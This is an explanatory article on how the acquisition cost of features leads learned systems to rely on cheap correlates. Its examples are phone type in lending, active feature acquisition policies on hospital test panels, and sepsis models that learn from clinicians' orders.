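# How the cost of observing features pushes learned systems toward cheap correlates

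## What a feature costs and when a cheap one is the right choice

Machine-learning systems predict outcomes from pieces of information, some of which are much easier to get than others. An online lender, for instance, can see whether an applicant is using an iPhone or an Android phone as soon as the applicant opens its website. Proof of income takes longer, because the lender may have to ask for payslips, or call the employer and wait for someone to find the file. Income, unlike phone type, bears directly on whether a person can repay a loan, but a model that must score applicants within seconds will use phone type instead.

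Berg, Burg and colleagues (2020), in *On the Rise of FinTechs*, studied a German online furniture shop that ships goods before billing for them, so each purchase on invoice works like a small, short-term loan. Default rates differed as much between iPhone and Android customers as between customers with a median credit-bureau score and those at the 80th percentile. They interpreted the type of phone as an easy stand-in for income data that a shop would otherwise struggle to collect.

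How hard it is to check an applicant's income depends on the lender. Scarcella's *Equifax hit with antitrust class action over work verification services* reports that, in a 2024 lawsuit against the data company Equifax, two mortgage lenders said their trade relies on quick electronic income checks and complained of the price. Calling employers instead can be slow. Since January 2026, Equifax has also sold a product that shows annual income next to the credit report when it has a record, according to PYMNTS's *Equifax Launches Employment and Income Data Alongside Credit Reports*. So one lender may spend several days getting the same fact about an applicant that another gets for a fee.

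A *feature* is information about a case that a system can use to predict or decide. Its *acquisition cost* is the money, time or effort needed to observe it at the moment of decision. A *causal feature* influences the outcome. A *cheap correlate* is a low-cost feature that varies with the outcome but does not cause it. For example, phone type is a cheap correlate of defaulting on a debt. It is not a cause, because giving an Android user an iPhone would not improve their finances.

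Whether a feature is causal is usually a judgment call. Nastl and Hardt (*Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, 2024) studied 16 prediction tasks and labeled a feature causal only if it almost certainly affects the outcome and it is hard to argue that the outcome affects the feature. For diabetes, they labeled education and past smoking causal, but not high blood pressure, because diabetes raises the risk of it. Obesity was in between, since it contributes to diabetes but insulin treatment can also add weight. A feature's cost doesn't show whether it is causal, since an expensive feature can also be a mere correlate.

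*Distribution shift* is a change between training and use in how features and outcomes are related. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) includes a task called ASSISTments, built from the records of an online tutoring platform. CatBoost, a standard method based on decision trees, predicted 94.3% of cases correctly on data like its training data and 58.4% on data from elsewhere. The drop shows that something changed, but not which feature stopped predicting the outcome. One common mechanism is *subpopulation shift*, studied in *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026), in which groups in the data become more or less frequent even if no individual case changes. A model that has learned a correlation from the majority group is then applied to more people for whom it does not hold.

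A *shortcut* is a feature that works on the training data but fails when conditions change. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) gives the example of a network that learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The designers want it to use shape, but another regularity in the pictures gives the same answers, so the network can't learn from the training data which one they meant. Later work often adds that a shortcut is non-causal. *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* (2025), for example, defines shortcuts as "easy but non-causal rules that fail under distribution shifts". Because a shortcut must fail when conditions change, a cheap correlate whose link to the outcome never changes is not one. Whether phone type is a shortcut depends on whether its link to the outcome changes.

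### Four costs that are easy to confuse

Turney's *Types of Cost in Inductive Concept Learning* lists nine broad types of cost in machine learning, from the cost of errors to the hours people spend preparing data. Four costs matter here, and they are easy to confuse because each can make a feature look "cheap".

One cost of a feature is the cost of acquiring it, which Turney calls the cost of a test. It can be money, time or harm to a patient, and it often varies. Several blood tests on one sample cost less than the same tests ordered separately. An exercise stress test can bring on heart failure, so its cost is higher for people who have the disease the doctor is looking for. Waiting for a result is also a cost, and *Anytime Induction of Low-cost, Low-error Classifiers* (2014) describes tests that involve such a wait as "delayed". Proof of income by telephone is one example.

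Supplying labels and checking answers during training are expenses separate from observing features. A label is the right answer for a training case, such as a diagnosis, and someone, such as a physician, has to supply it. Active learning methods reduce the number of labels needed by choosing which unlabeled cases to send to the expert, but they normally assume the features of every case are already known. *Verification cost* is the time or effort an evaluator needs to check whether an answer is correct. It can distort what a system learns even when every feature is free at the moment of use, because a hurried evaluator may reward answers that only look right.

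A feature can also be difficult to extract from an input that the system already holds. A photograph contains both the animal and the grass behind it at no extra cost, yet the grass may be much easier for a network to pick up. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) calls this ease *availability* and distinguishes it from *predictivity*, meaning how reliably a feature indicates the label. The paper's experiments tested how far availability alone can pull a model toward the less predictive feature. Availability overlaps somewhat with acquisition cost, since Turney points out that the running time needed to compute a feature is a kind of test cost. But running time can be budgeted, whereas availability describes which features training tends to find even when none of them carries a cost.

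The last of the four is the cost of faking a feature, which falls on the person the system is judging. The clearest measurements come from *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020). The researchers built a smartphone app that recorded how 1,557 people in Kenya used their phones, and paid participants to change particular habits. Outgoing calls and texts were easier to manipulate than incoming ones, and texts were easier than calls. The average length of calls was easier to manipulate than its variability. The app recorded all of these passively, so habits that were about equally easy to observe differed a good deal in how hard they were to fake.

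Faking can also cause distribution shift. Once people know that a habit earns them money, the habit no longer indicates what it used to. In the Kenyan experiment, revealing the decision rule lowered the predictive performance of standard methods by 23% on average, compared with about 8% for a method that accounted for manipulation costs. If a lender's phone-based score becomes less accurate, the decline may therefore reflect what it costs borrowers to change their behavior, which is different from what the lender pays for information.

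### The rule for buying a feature

When is a feature worth its acquisition cost? The formal study of this question is old. *One if by Land, Two if by Sea* (2026) traces it back at least to the statistician David Blackwell, who compared experiments by how far they reduce expected loss, where loss is a number for how bad a decision turns out to be. The rule is short:

> Buy the feature if (expected loss without it) − (expected loss with it) > λ × (its cost).

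The cost penalty λ converts dollars or days into the units used to measure the system's errors. A high λ means that the designer would rather tolerate some mistakes than spend money or time on tests. *A Survey on Active Feature Acquisition Strategies* (Aronsson, Rahbar and Chehreghani, 2025) treats the same trade-off, with α in place of λ, as central to active feature acquisition (AFA), the field that trains systems to choose which features to acquire for each case. If the loss is log loss, a standard choice, the expected reduction in loss from observing a feature is the *expected information gain*, which is how much the observation is expected to reduce uncertainty about the outcome.

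The value of observing a feature depends on the information the system already has. *The Value of Information in Retrospect* (2018) defines the value of a second source of data as the additional fall in loss, given the first. A good free signal therefore lowers the value of observing another feature, which is why cheap correlates can displace better information.

The rule also depends on how much errors cost relative to tests. According to Turney, it is rational to buy every test that seems to have some predictive value if errors cost far more than tests, and to buy none if errors cost far less. A system that buys no tests may therefore be working correctly.

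Classically, free information cannot hurt an agent on average, because the agent can always ignore it. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) proves a version of this for a cautious agent who is unsure of the probabilities, and shows that free information can have negative value if the agent must act on whatever it observes. When a system has free access to a better feature and still relies on a worse one, the cost of observing the better feature can't be the reason.

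The rule as written evaluates only the next feature to acquire. Aronsson and colleagues note that two features can each be uninformative alone but decisive together, in which case the rule would acquire neither. A more important limitation here is that the expected losses come from training data, and most AFA methods assume that the cases they are used on follow the same distribution.

### A worked example

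Suppose two outcomes are equally likely, and a wrong prediction has a loss of 1 and a right one has a loss of 0. Let λ = 1, so that prices and errors are in the same units. A free signal is right 80% of the time, and a paid test is right 95% of the time. The two are conditionally independent, meaning that once we know the outcome, knowing one result doesn't help us predict the other.

Without the test, the system follows the free signal and has an error rate of 0.20. With the test, it has to choose between the two only when they disagree. The test is right and the signal wrong in 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19 of all cases, and the reverse happens in 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.04. The system should therefore always follow the test, which lowers its error rate to 0.05. The free signal can still change the system's confidence, but not its prediction.

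The test lowers the error by 0.15, so it is worth using only if it costs less than that. At a cost of 0.20, the system rightly skips the test and relies entirely on the cheap correlate.

Now let the free signal's accuracy fall to 55%, barely better than a coin toss, while the test stays as good as before. The total loss per case, errors plus payments, looks like this:

| Policy | Free signal right 80% of the time | Free signal right 55% of the time |
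|---|---|---|
| Use the free signal alone | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Buy the test at a price of 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Buy the test at a price of 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

A system that keeps skipping the test after the shift loses 0.45 per case, when it could lose 0.25 by buying the test. If the test had cost 0.10, the system would have bought it from the start, and its error would have stayed at 0.05 after the shift.

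Given what the system knew, it was right not to buy the test at 0.20, because buying it would have wasted 0.05 on every case. Relying on a cheap correlate can be optimal, and the harm in this example comes from a shift that the price did not reflect. If a fraction s of future cases will come from the shifted world, and the system can't tell which, skipping the test costs 0.20 + 0.25s per case on average and buying it costs 0.25. A designer should therefore buy the test only if they expect s to exceed one in five.

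Small shifts don't matter much either. When the test costs 0.20, skipping it remains the better policy until the free signal's accuracy drops below 75%.

### How often cheap correlates fail

The example was built so that the shift would hurt performance, and real correlates may be more reliable. Nastl and Hardt looked for cases in which a model restricted to causal features does better in a new setting, such as a different population, than a model that uses all features. They found none in 16 tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. The models that used all features were more accurate on both familiar and new data. In separate simulations, models restricted to causal features did better only after a strong shift.

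Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, offer an explanation. They re-examined three of the tasks in which causal features had done worst and found that many of the non-causal features had hardly changed their relation to the outcome, while several of the supposedly causal ones had changed a lot. Either those features had been wrongly labelled as causal or some unmeasured cause was interfering. In simulated data, the model with only causal features performed better when the non-causal features reversed their relation to the outcome between training and testing. When that relation held steady, the model with all the features performed better.

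This fits the worked example, since a correlate's link to the outcome may break but can also last for years without being causal. However, these studies compare a model that has only causal features with one that has every feature, and all the features are free. The lender would keep the phone type either way and is deciding whether to pay for proof of income as well. The finding that more features usually help, if anything, favors paying.

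Reliance on a correlate is not evidence of a fault. Showing that a model relies on one too much requires a benchmark for how much it should. Hermann and colleagues provide a benchmark for the case where observing features has no cost. They measure how much the model uses the shortcut and subtract how much the statistically optimal classifier would use it, which is often more than zero. When observing features has a cost, the benchmark must include it.

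What a particular case can show depends on which feature was cheap, which was costly, and whether the evidence isolates cost as the reason for relying on the cheap one. The last is the hardest to establish. In the worked example, cost is clearly the reason, because the system's choice changes when the cost falls from 0.20 to 0.10 while the signal and the test stay the same. Real cases are rarely so clear. The costly feature may have been missing from the training data, the law may have forbidden its use, or the cheap feature may simply have predicted better. The most useful evidence comes from cases where the cost fell and little else changed. For example, if lenders now get verified income along with the credit report but rely on the phone exactly as much as before, the wait for payslips was probably not why they relied on it.

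## Clinical policies that choose which tests to buy

The two-signal example involved one paid test and one decision, but a hospital offers dozens of tests, and the result of one affects whether the next is worth ordering. *Distribution Guided Active Feature Acquisition* (Li and Oliva, 2024) gives the example of a doctor who orders a biopsy if a blood test value is low and an MRI scan if it is high. AFA systems try to learn such sequences from past cases. They are good for studying the effect of cost because medical tests have published prices, and a researcher can change the penalty on spending without changing the patients or the tests.

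### How a policy buys tests one at a time

An AFA system has a *predictor*, which outputs a diagnosis from the available results, and a *policy*, which picks the next test or stops testing. The predictor's input normally includes a marker for each feature that shows whether the system has observed it, because a missing value filled in as zero would otherwise look like a measured zero.

For each new patient, the process runs as follows:

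1. The system starts with the free features, such as age or vital signs.
2. The policy scores every test that it has not bought and can still afford.
3. If the best score is high enough, it buys that test, adds the result to what it knows and goes back to step 2.
4. Otherwise it stops, and the predictor outputs a diagnosis.

Training normally uses past cases with every feature and the right answer on record, as Aronsson and colleagues describe. A designer can therefore simulate any sequence of purchases on old records for free, and costs arise only with new patients. The standard objective is:

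The objective is to minimize the average of (prediction loss + λ × total cost of the tests bought), with a total cost of at most B for every patient.

B is the hard budget, and the cost penalty λ is also called a soft budget. Most studies use only one of the two. *AFABench* (Schütz, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the first standard benchmark for AFA methods, tests the two settings separately. With only a hard budget, λ is zero, so the policy has no reason to save money and buys tests until it can't afford another. A policy with only a cost penalty could buy every test, so it has to learn when to stop.

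Aronsson and Chehreghani (2026), in *Non-Myopic Active Feature Acquisition via Pathwise Policy Gradients*, prove that the best soft-budget policy does at least as well as the best hard-budget policy with the same average cost, because it can stop testing early for easy patients and spend more on difficult ones.

The simplest policies are greedy, which means that they look only one purchase ahead. Bingham (2026), in *The Lagrangian Structure of Cost-Penalized Active Feature Acquisition*, analyzes a greedy policy with this score:

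> Score of a test = expected information gain − λ × its price.

This is the earlier rule for buying a feature, with uncertainty about the diagnosis as the loss. The policy buys the test with the highest score and stops when no score is above zero. It estimates a test's expected information gain by drawing 50 plausible results from a generative model, given the information already collected about the patient. The predictor then computes how uncertain the diagnosis would be after each result, and the estimate is the average fall in uncertainty. Information gain is measured in *nats*, so λ is in nats per dollar. Learning the result of a fair coin toss gives 0.69 nats.

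Many greedy methods divide the gain by the price instead of subtracting the price. This seems to make little difference. When Bingham ran both versions on hospital records with the same stopping rule, their average spending differed by 13 cents and their diagnoses were about equally good.

### What a greedy policy misses

Suppose that a disease is present if and only if exactly one of two markers is abnormal (an XOR relationship), and that each marker is independently abnormal in half of all patients. Knowing one marker leaves the chance of disease at 50%, so the expected information gain of either test alone is zero and its score is negative at any price. The greedy policy therefore guesses without buying either test.

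Together, the two tests would settle the diagnosis, a gain of 0.69 nats. If they cost $10 each and λ is 0.005, their combined price is equivalent to 0.10 nats, and a policy that looked two purchases ahead would buy both. The greedy policy would buy neither, even if they cost a cent each. So a policy's failure to buy any tests doesn't by itself show that they were too expensive.

In a milder example of the same problem, also from Bingham, the outcome is the sum of two independent measurements and some noise, all with equal variance. Either measurement alone is worth 0.20 nats, and the other then adds 0.35. If each costs the equivalent of 0.25 nats, a greedy policy rejects both, although the pair would yield 0.55 nats for 0.50.

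To find out how common this is among real tests, Bingham sampled 200 groups of tests from hospital records and divided the sum of their separate gains by their joint gain. A ratio of 1 means that judging tests one at a time loses nothing, and XOR has a ratio of 0. For groups of up to three tests, the average was 0.995 and the lowest was 0.705. Some combinations clearly have a joint gain larger than the sum of their separate gains, including troponin (a marker of heart damage) with cortisol when certain other results are known. Such combinations don't seem typical, though a sample of 200 can easily miss the groups with the lowest ratios.

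Reinforcement learning is one of several ways to look further ahead. The policy practices on simulated patients, where it is charged for each test and penalized for a bad prediction at the end, and it gradually adjusts its choices to reduce the total. It can learn to buy a test whose benefit comes only later. Training is difficult because the policy gets feedback on its prediction only after the last purchase, so it is hard to tell which purchases helped (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2021, *Towards Robust Active Feature Acquisition*).

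Other methods look ahead without reinforcement learning. One, AACO, estimates how useful whole groups of unbought tests would be for the current patient. Huang, Dinh and Oliva (2025) consider this too slow, so in *Information Templates* they instead learn a small library of sets of tests that are useful together. Their policy picks the most promising set and buys the cheapest test in it that hasn't been bought yet. Aronsson and Chehreghani allow partial purchases during training, so standard optimization methods can adjust a whole sequence of purchases at once.

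Schütz and colleagues designed an artificial dataset, CUBE-NM, to show which methods look ahead. Each case has several blocks of ten features, but only one block contains information about the right answer. A separate context feature shows which block that is but reveals nothing about the answer on its own, so a greedy policy assigns it no value. All features cost the same. With five blocks and no noise, the best policy reads the context feature first and needs 3.25 purchases on average to be right every time. Schütz and colleagues derive an average of 8.9 for a greedy policy. It buys far too many features here because of the same shortsightedness that kept it from buying any in the XOR case.

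They then recorded what four methods bought on this dataset under a hard budget:

| Method | Type | Did it buy the context feature? |
|---|---|---|
| OL | Reinforcement learning | Consistently, but not always first |
| JAFA | Reinforcement learning | Never |
| AACO | Lookahead without reinforcement learning | No |
| GDFS | Greedy | Sometimes, probably because of unstable training |

OL made the best predictions at small budgets. AACO also beat the greedy methods, so CUBE-NM must have good strategies that don't use the context feature. JAFA could have learned to look ahead but didn't, so a method's type is evidently a poor guide to whether it looks ahead. On many of the benchmark's real datasets, greedy methods did about as well as any and took much less time to train.

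### A $30 budget for 21 possible diagnoses

Bingham's main experiment used records of 202,971 hospital admissions from MIMIC-IV, a database from one Boston medical center. The system had to identify which of 21 acute conditions, such as stroke or sepsis, each patient had. Vital signs were free. The other features came in 30 panels of tests, each priced at 2026 Medicare rates, up to $80.46 per panel. A full workup cost $408.80, but the system could spend at most $30 per patient.

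The main measure of success was *macro-F1*. For each condition, precision is the share of patients diagnosed with it who have it, and recall is the share of patients with the condition who receive the diagnosis. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which is high only if both are high. Macro-F1 is the plain average of F1 over all conditions, so a rare condition counts as much as a common one. A system that gave every patient the same diagnosis would score zero on 20 of the 21 conditions, and its macro-F1 could not exceed 0.048.

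On a sample of 2,000 patients, Bingham varied the cost penalty and left everything else unchanged:

| λ (nats per dollar) | Macro-F1 | Average spending | Panels bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.193 | $28.48 | 3.7 |
| 0.001 | 0.195 | $27.77 | 3.7 |
| 0.0025 | 0.189 | $25.81 | 3.4 |
| 0.005 | 0.176 | $20.32 | 2.6 |
| 0.01 | 0.128 | $9.38 | 1.1 |
| 0.02 | 0.089 | $2.85 | 0.3 |
| 0.05 | 0.060 | $0.00 | 0.0 |

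Cost caused the change here, because nothing else differed between the rows. A small penalty did no measurable harm. Spending fell most sharply between a λ of 0.005 and 0.01, and a rough calculation shows why. On the full test set, the tests that the policy bought reduced uncertainty by about 0.2 nats in total, or roughly 0.01 nats per dollar. Once λ reaches 0.01, the penalty for spending a dollar is at least as large as the average reduction in uncertainty from spending it.

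The 0.060 in the last row is higher than the system could achieve by giving every patient the same diagnosis, so its predictions must have varied between patients. Bingham describes this result as predicting from base rates, but the obvious source of the variation is the free vital signs, which the system fell back on when tests became too expensive.

Buying nothing was sensible with λ at 0.05, because spending $30 then counts as a loss of 1.5 nats, several times what the tests would have gained. If there is a mistake, it is in the choice of λ. Bingham used 0.005 for the main results after trying several values on separate validation data.

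Even with no penalty, the system diagnosed only about one patient in five correctly. Bingham leaves budgets above $30 to later work, so it is unclear how much of the low accuracy is due to the cap and how much to the limits of laboratory tests. The setup also favored the policy, because it could buy any test on record for the admission, including tests from days after a doctor would have needed a diagnosis, and a doctor's decision to order a test can itself be informative.

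The sweep doesn't show that the system replaced good tests with cheap stand-ins. Bingham has yet to check whether the policy buys the panels a clinician would expect, such as troponin for a suspected heart attack. The expensive features here measure the disease more closely, but they don't cause it in the way that income causes loan repayment. Troponin, for example, is an effect of a heart attack, because it enters the blood when heart muscle is damaged.

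### Seven methods that bought almost nothing

Bingham also ran nine published AFA methods on the full MIMIC-IV data with a $30 budget. Seven bought nothing in at least 87.5% of cases, a pattern known as collapse. Results for some of the methods are below. EDDI is an older greedy method, labeled "ma2018" in the paper, and AACO-NN is a variant of AACO.

| Method | Stopped without buying | Average spending | Macro-F1 |
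|---|---|---|---|
| OL | 100% | $0.00 | 0.018 |
| DIME | 96.9% | $0.89 | 0.027 |
| EDDI | 87.5% | $3.35 | 0.061 |
| AACO | 0% | $23.48 | 0.162 |
| AACO-NN | 0% | $24.28 | 0.169 |
| Bingham's policy | 0% | $27.07 | 0.180 |

If DIME bought tests for only 3.1% of patients and averaged $0.89 across all patients, it spent about $29 per patient tested. The same calculation for EDDI gives about $27. These policies apparently spent either nothing or almost the whole budget on each patient, which suggests that the obstacle was the first purchase.

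That would fit Bingham's explanation. A greedy policy stops at the start if every test has a score of zero or less, and a heavy enough penalty guarantees such scores. But Bingham did not check whether the seven methods met this condition, and leaves the direct check, computing each method's highest score for a new patient, to future work. Part of the explanation also fits the data badly. Bingham expects collapse where initial uncertainty is low, but uncertainty about the diagnosis started at 2.85 nats, close to the maximum of 3.04 for 21 conditions, while the gain from each test was small.

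Poor tuning is another possible explanation. Bingham acknowledges that nobody had tuned the collapsed methods for this combination of costs and rare conditions. A penalty's effect depends on the units of the prices. Schütz and colleagues mostly give every feature a cost of 1, and they adjust the penalty for each method and dataset until the number of purchases covers a useful range. A penalty suited to those prices would be about 14 times as heavy if applied to panels that cost $13.65 on average. With proper tuning, DIME and EDDI were often among the best methods in the benchmark.

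Bingham's second experiment is the strongest evidence against a built-in tendency to collapse. It used a separate group of 64,766 admissions and allowed only tests recorded in the first 12 hours. DIME spent $25.73 per case and EDDI spent $22.12. EDDI's macro-F1 was 0.170, close to the 0.188 of Bingham's policy, which spent $17.28. Scores aren't comparable between the two groups of patients, but the panel prices and the $30 budget were the same, so prices alone can't explain why two methods that bought almost nothing in one experiment used most of the budget in the other. The data, the training or the penalty must have made the difference.

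The paper also gives two accounts of what prevents collapse. In the theoretical part, Bingham writes that "a hard budget does not prevent collapse", because a cap on spending doesn't require any spending. In the discussion of the results, however, Bingham says that AACO, AACO-NN and the paper's own policy avoided collapse because of their hard budget, and describes the two AACO methods as reinforcement learning trained under such a budget. Schütz and colleagues instead describe AACO as a method with no reinforcement learning and no training stage.

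The two accounts are compatible only if "hard budget" means two different things. A hard budget that replaces the cost penalty does prevent collapse, because the policy then gains nothing by stopping early. A hard budget added to a penalty only caps spending, and a strong enough penalty can still make the policy stop far below the cap. Bingham's policy has both, and in the λ sweep it collapsed completely at 0.05 with the $30 budget still in place. It avoided collapse in the main experiment because the penalty was mild.

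### Where the savings came from

A cost penalty can change behavior in two ways. It can move cheap tests up the order of purchase, or it can make the policy stop sooner. Bingham separated the two on the same 2,000 patients, with λ at 0.005:

| Policy | Macro-F1 | Average spending |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore price and spend the budget | 0.194 | $29.05 |
| Penalize price in the order of tests and spend the budget | 0.190 | $28.52 |
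| Penalize price in the order and stop when no score is above zero | 0.176 | $20.31 |

Penalizing price in the ordering of tests changed little. Adding the stopping rule cut spending by 29% and macro-F1 by 7%. In this experiment, cost pressure mainly made the policy stop early.

However, the comparison cannot detect any shift toward cheap tests caused by the $30 cap, because the cap applied to all three policies and kept them all from buying the most expensive panels. The penalty of 0.005 was also small. It takes only 0.07 nats off the score of an average panel, and a larger penalty might well reorder the tests.

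Whether stopping early is worthwhile depends on the task. On a small chronic kidney disease dataset, Bingham's policy stopped after spending $12.41 and reached a macro-F1 of 0.966. Buying every test cost $25 and raised the score only to 0.974.

The result was less favorable on PhysioNet, a dataset of 12,000 intensive-care patients used to predict who will die in the hospital. The policy had enough money to buy every panel, but it stopped after spending $22.10 and scored 0.625. Buying every panel for $74 gave a score of 0.671. Each score is an average of only five runs, so their uncertainty ranges just overlap, but the difference is probably real.

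The penalty explains little of this gap. The same policy with λ set to zero spent $39.34 and scored only 0.630. Cost could not have stopped it from ordering more panels, so something else must have, such as an estimate that none of the remaining panels would help. If so, that estimate was wrong, either because the generative model was inaccurate or because the remaining panels were useful only in combination.

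Accuracy was about 87% in all three cases. Since 14.2% of the patients died, predicting survival for everyone would be right about 86% of the time. The benefit of the extra tests shows only in macro-F1, which gives deaths and survivals equal weight. A hospital that judged the system by accuracy alone would conclude that $50 worth of tests per patient made no difference.

### Most of the accuracy at a fraction of the cost

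A policy can save money by choosing better tests as well as by stopping early. *Active Feature Acquisition by Distilling an Oracle Teacher* (Meng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) introduces OracleImitator, which learns to choose tests from a teacher. During training, the teacher has access to the right diagnosis and the results of tests that the system has not bought yet. It ranks those tests by how large the predictor's error would be with each result added. A second model then learns to imitate the ranking using only the features that would be visible in practice.

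Meng and colleagues tested the method on 560 patients with glioma, a type of brain tumor. Basic clinical data were free. The other six sources had costs based on how complex they are to obtain, from 2 units for a pathology report or a tissue image to 4 units for each of three molecular profiles. OracleImitator achieved 90% of the accuracy gain from using all the data, at under a quarter of the total cost of 19 units.

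A quarter of the total covers the pathology report and the tissue image but not much else, and patients generally started with the report. The report is cheap only because a specialist has already done the expensive work of examining the tissue and recorded a judgment in it.

It also helped that the cheap sources were among the most informative. To test how much this mattered, Meng and colleagues shuffled the costs so that the most informative sources became the most expensive. OracleImitator's average accuracy over all budgets fell only slightly, from 0.806 to 0.800. The strongest competing method fell from 0.802 to 0.763 and dropped from second place to last. So some methods do well partly because good information is cheap, but OracleImitator doesn't seem to depend on this.

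OracleImitator can't collapse because it has no option to stop. It ranks tests without regard to price, then buys the highest-ranked one it can afford until it can't afford any more. This avoids having to choose λ, but it also means buying tests for easy patients who don't need them. Imitation is also limited by the data available. Meng and colleagues estimated that even a perfect imitator, given only the free clinical data, could predict the teacher's choice for about half of the glioma patients.

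Researchers also report gains from methods that look ahead. Aronsson and Chehreghani compared theirs with seven others on 12 datasets. It beat greedy methods on datasets where some features had only delayed value, such as CUBE-NM, and remained competitive on the rest.

### Patients who differ from the training data

None of these results shows what happens when the relation between features and diagnoses changes. Bingham, Schütz et al., and Meng et al. all evaluated their policies on held-out cases from the datasets used for training. Shuffling the costs, as Meng et al. did, changes which tests are affordable but not what their results mean. Bingham calls for evaluation at other hospitals before any clinical use.

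The closest work on distribution shift concerns patients unlike those in the training data. Li and colleagues point out that an AFA system faced with a disease absent from its training data may buy an arbitrary set of tests and then output one of the diagnoses it was trained on. They added a detector that uses an incomplete set of features to estimate whether a patient resembles the training data, and they rewarded the policy for buying features that help the detector. Li and Oliva built the same idea into a larger system, aiming to steer purchases toward more robust features. To make the detector easier to evaluate, Li and colleagues removed the option to stop and fixed the number of purchases, so their experiments do not test whether cost pressure makes a policy stop too early when conditions change.

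A detector that flags unfamiliar patients would also miss some important changes. If many more patients start taking a drug that slows the heart, a normal pulse becomes weaker evidence against sepsis, even though every reading looks ordinary. A policy that has learned to stop after the free vital signs would keep skipping the paid tests, as in the two-signal example.

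## Hospital models that learn from test orders and bills

In the experiments on buying tests, a policy received each result as soon as it bought the test. In a hospital, the result can take hours or days, but the order enters the electronic record as soon as a doctor places it. A doctor who orders a blood culture, which checks whether bacteria grow in a blood sample, probably suspects an infection. A model that must warn staff early can use the order long before the result arrives, and it may then learn what the doctor suspects instead of what is happening in the patient's body.

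A test order is easier to obtain than the result, mostly because the result arrives later, and the order correlates with infection. Doctors also use substitutes. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) point out in *Biases in electronic health record data* that a white blood cell count is a quick substitute for finding the bacteria, which a culture may take several days to confirm. Doctors might not need the count if they could detect bacteria instantly.

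### How much an order reveals

Agniel and colleagues took the records of 669,452 patients seen at two Boston hospitals in 2005–2006 and checked who was alive three years later. They first examined whether patients had been given each of 272 common laboratory tests, ignoring the results. After adjustment for age, sex and race, having the test on record was associated with survival for 233 of the 272. For 211 of those, tested patients were more likely to die, and for the other 22, which included cholesterol tests and others typical of routine checkups, they were less likely to.

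The researchers then compared a model given a test's result with one given only its timing, meaning the hour, the day of the week and the time since the patient's last test of the same kind. For 174 tests, at least one of the two models predicted better than age, sex and race alone. The timing model did better than the result model for 118 of those tests, or 68%.

Among patients with a normal white blood cell count at 4 a.m., 85.4% survived three years, a lower rate than among patients tested at 4 p.m. whose count was abnormally low (93.0%) or high (91.4%). Doctors seldom test people at 4 a.m. unless they are worried about them. Early-morning tests are also much more likely than afternoon tests to involve people already admitted to the hospital, but this explained only part of the difference in survival.

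Much of timing's advantage over test results came from the gap between tests. When the models used only one test per patient, so that there was no gap, the result was the best single predictor for 106 of 248 tests and the hour of the day was the best for 104. For lactate and troponin, which matter in emergencies, the result predicted better than the timing even when the gap was included.

Delay can't explain these findings, because the models had the test results without waiting for them. The timing of tests was predictive because a doctor's decision to test reflects the physical exam, the patient's complaint and the doctor's intuition, most of which isn't recorded in any other form. The study therefore shows that test orders are strong signals, but not that a model short of time will rely on them.

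### Sepsis warnings before doctors act

Sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, is a better test because a warning is useful mainly before treatment starts. Epic, which sells electronic record software, released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model rescored every patient every 20 minutes. Its inputs included antibiotics, so a doctor who started treating a suspected infection could raise the patient's score.

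*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested this model on 77,582 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. The main measure was AUROC, the chance that a model scores a random patient with sepsis higher than a random patient without it. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect model.

| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
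|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hospital stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before that point and before doctors acted | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The first row includes scores from after sepsis had set in, so it isn't a forecast. The second row uses the usual method for evaluating such models. This method gives the model credit for patients whom doctors had already noticed, because in 85% of sepsis cases doctors had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test before the patient met the criteria. The third row removes that credit, and a flagged patient was then about as likely to have sepsis as any other patient.

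The pattern across orders also suggests that the model's predictions reflect clinicians' suspicion. AUROC was 0.53 using only predictions from before the blood culture order, and 0.61 using only those from before fluids, which are a weaker sign of infection. Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, said in a news release quoted in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* that she suspected some of the model's data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion".

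However, an earlier cutoff also leaves the model with less data. The median sepsis patient had 22 orders on record when doctors first acted, and 79 by the time they met the sepsis criteria. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple baseline model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but not doctors' orders. Its performance also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. If Epic's model would have lost the same 0.09 without relying on doctors' actions, that reliance explains only about 0.06 of its 0.15 drop. This estimate is rough because the two models differ in other ways, but I would not attribute the whole drop to the model picking up on doctors' suspicions.

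### The second version of the model

In 2022, Epic released a new version of its sepsis model that hospitals can tune on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. For predictions made before patients met the sepsis criteria, the model's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. For predictions made before doctors acted, it ranged from 0.80 to 0.90, and it fell by no more than 0.03 at any health system. The model's correct flags came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the doctors' first order, depending on the health system.

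The new version did improve on the old one, which ran in the background on the same patients and did worse everywhere. But comparing its 0.80 with Kamran and colleagues' 0.47 exaggerates the improvement, because Wong and colleagues included emergency patients, many of whom go home and are easy to recognize as low-risk. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) report results for a locally trained second version on 198,494 visits to a Massachusetts health system. Its AUROC was 0.89 overall but only 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department.

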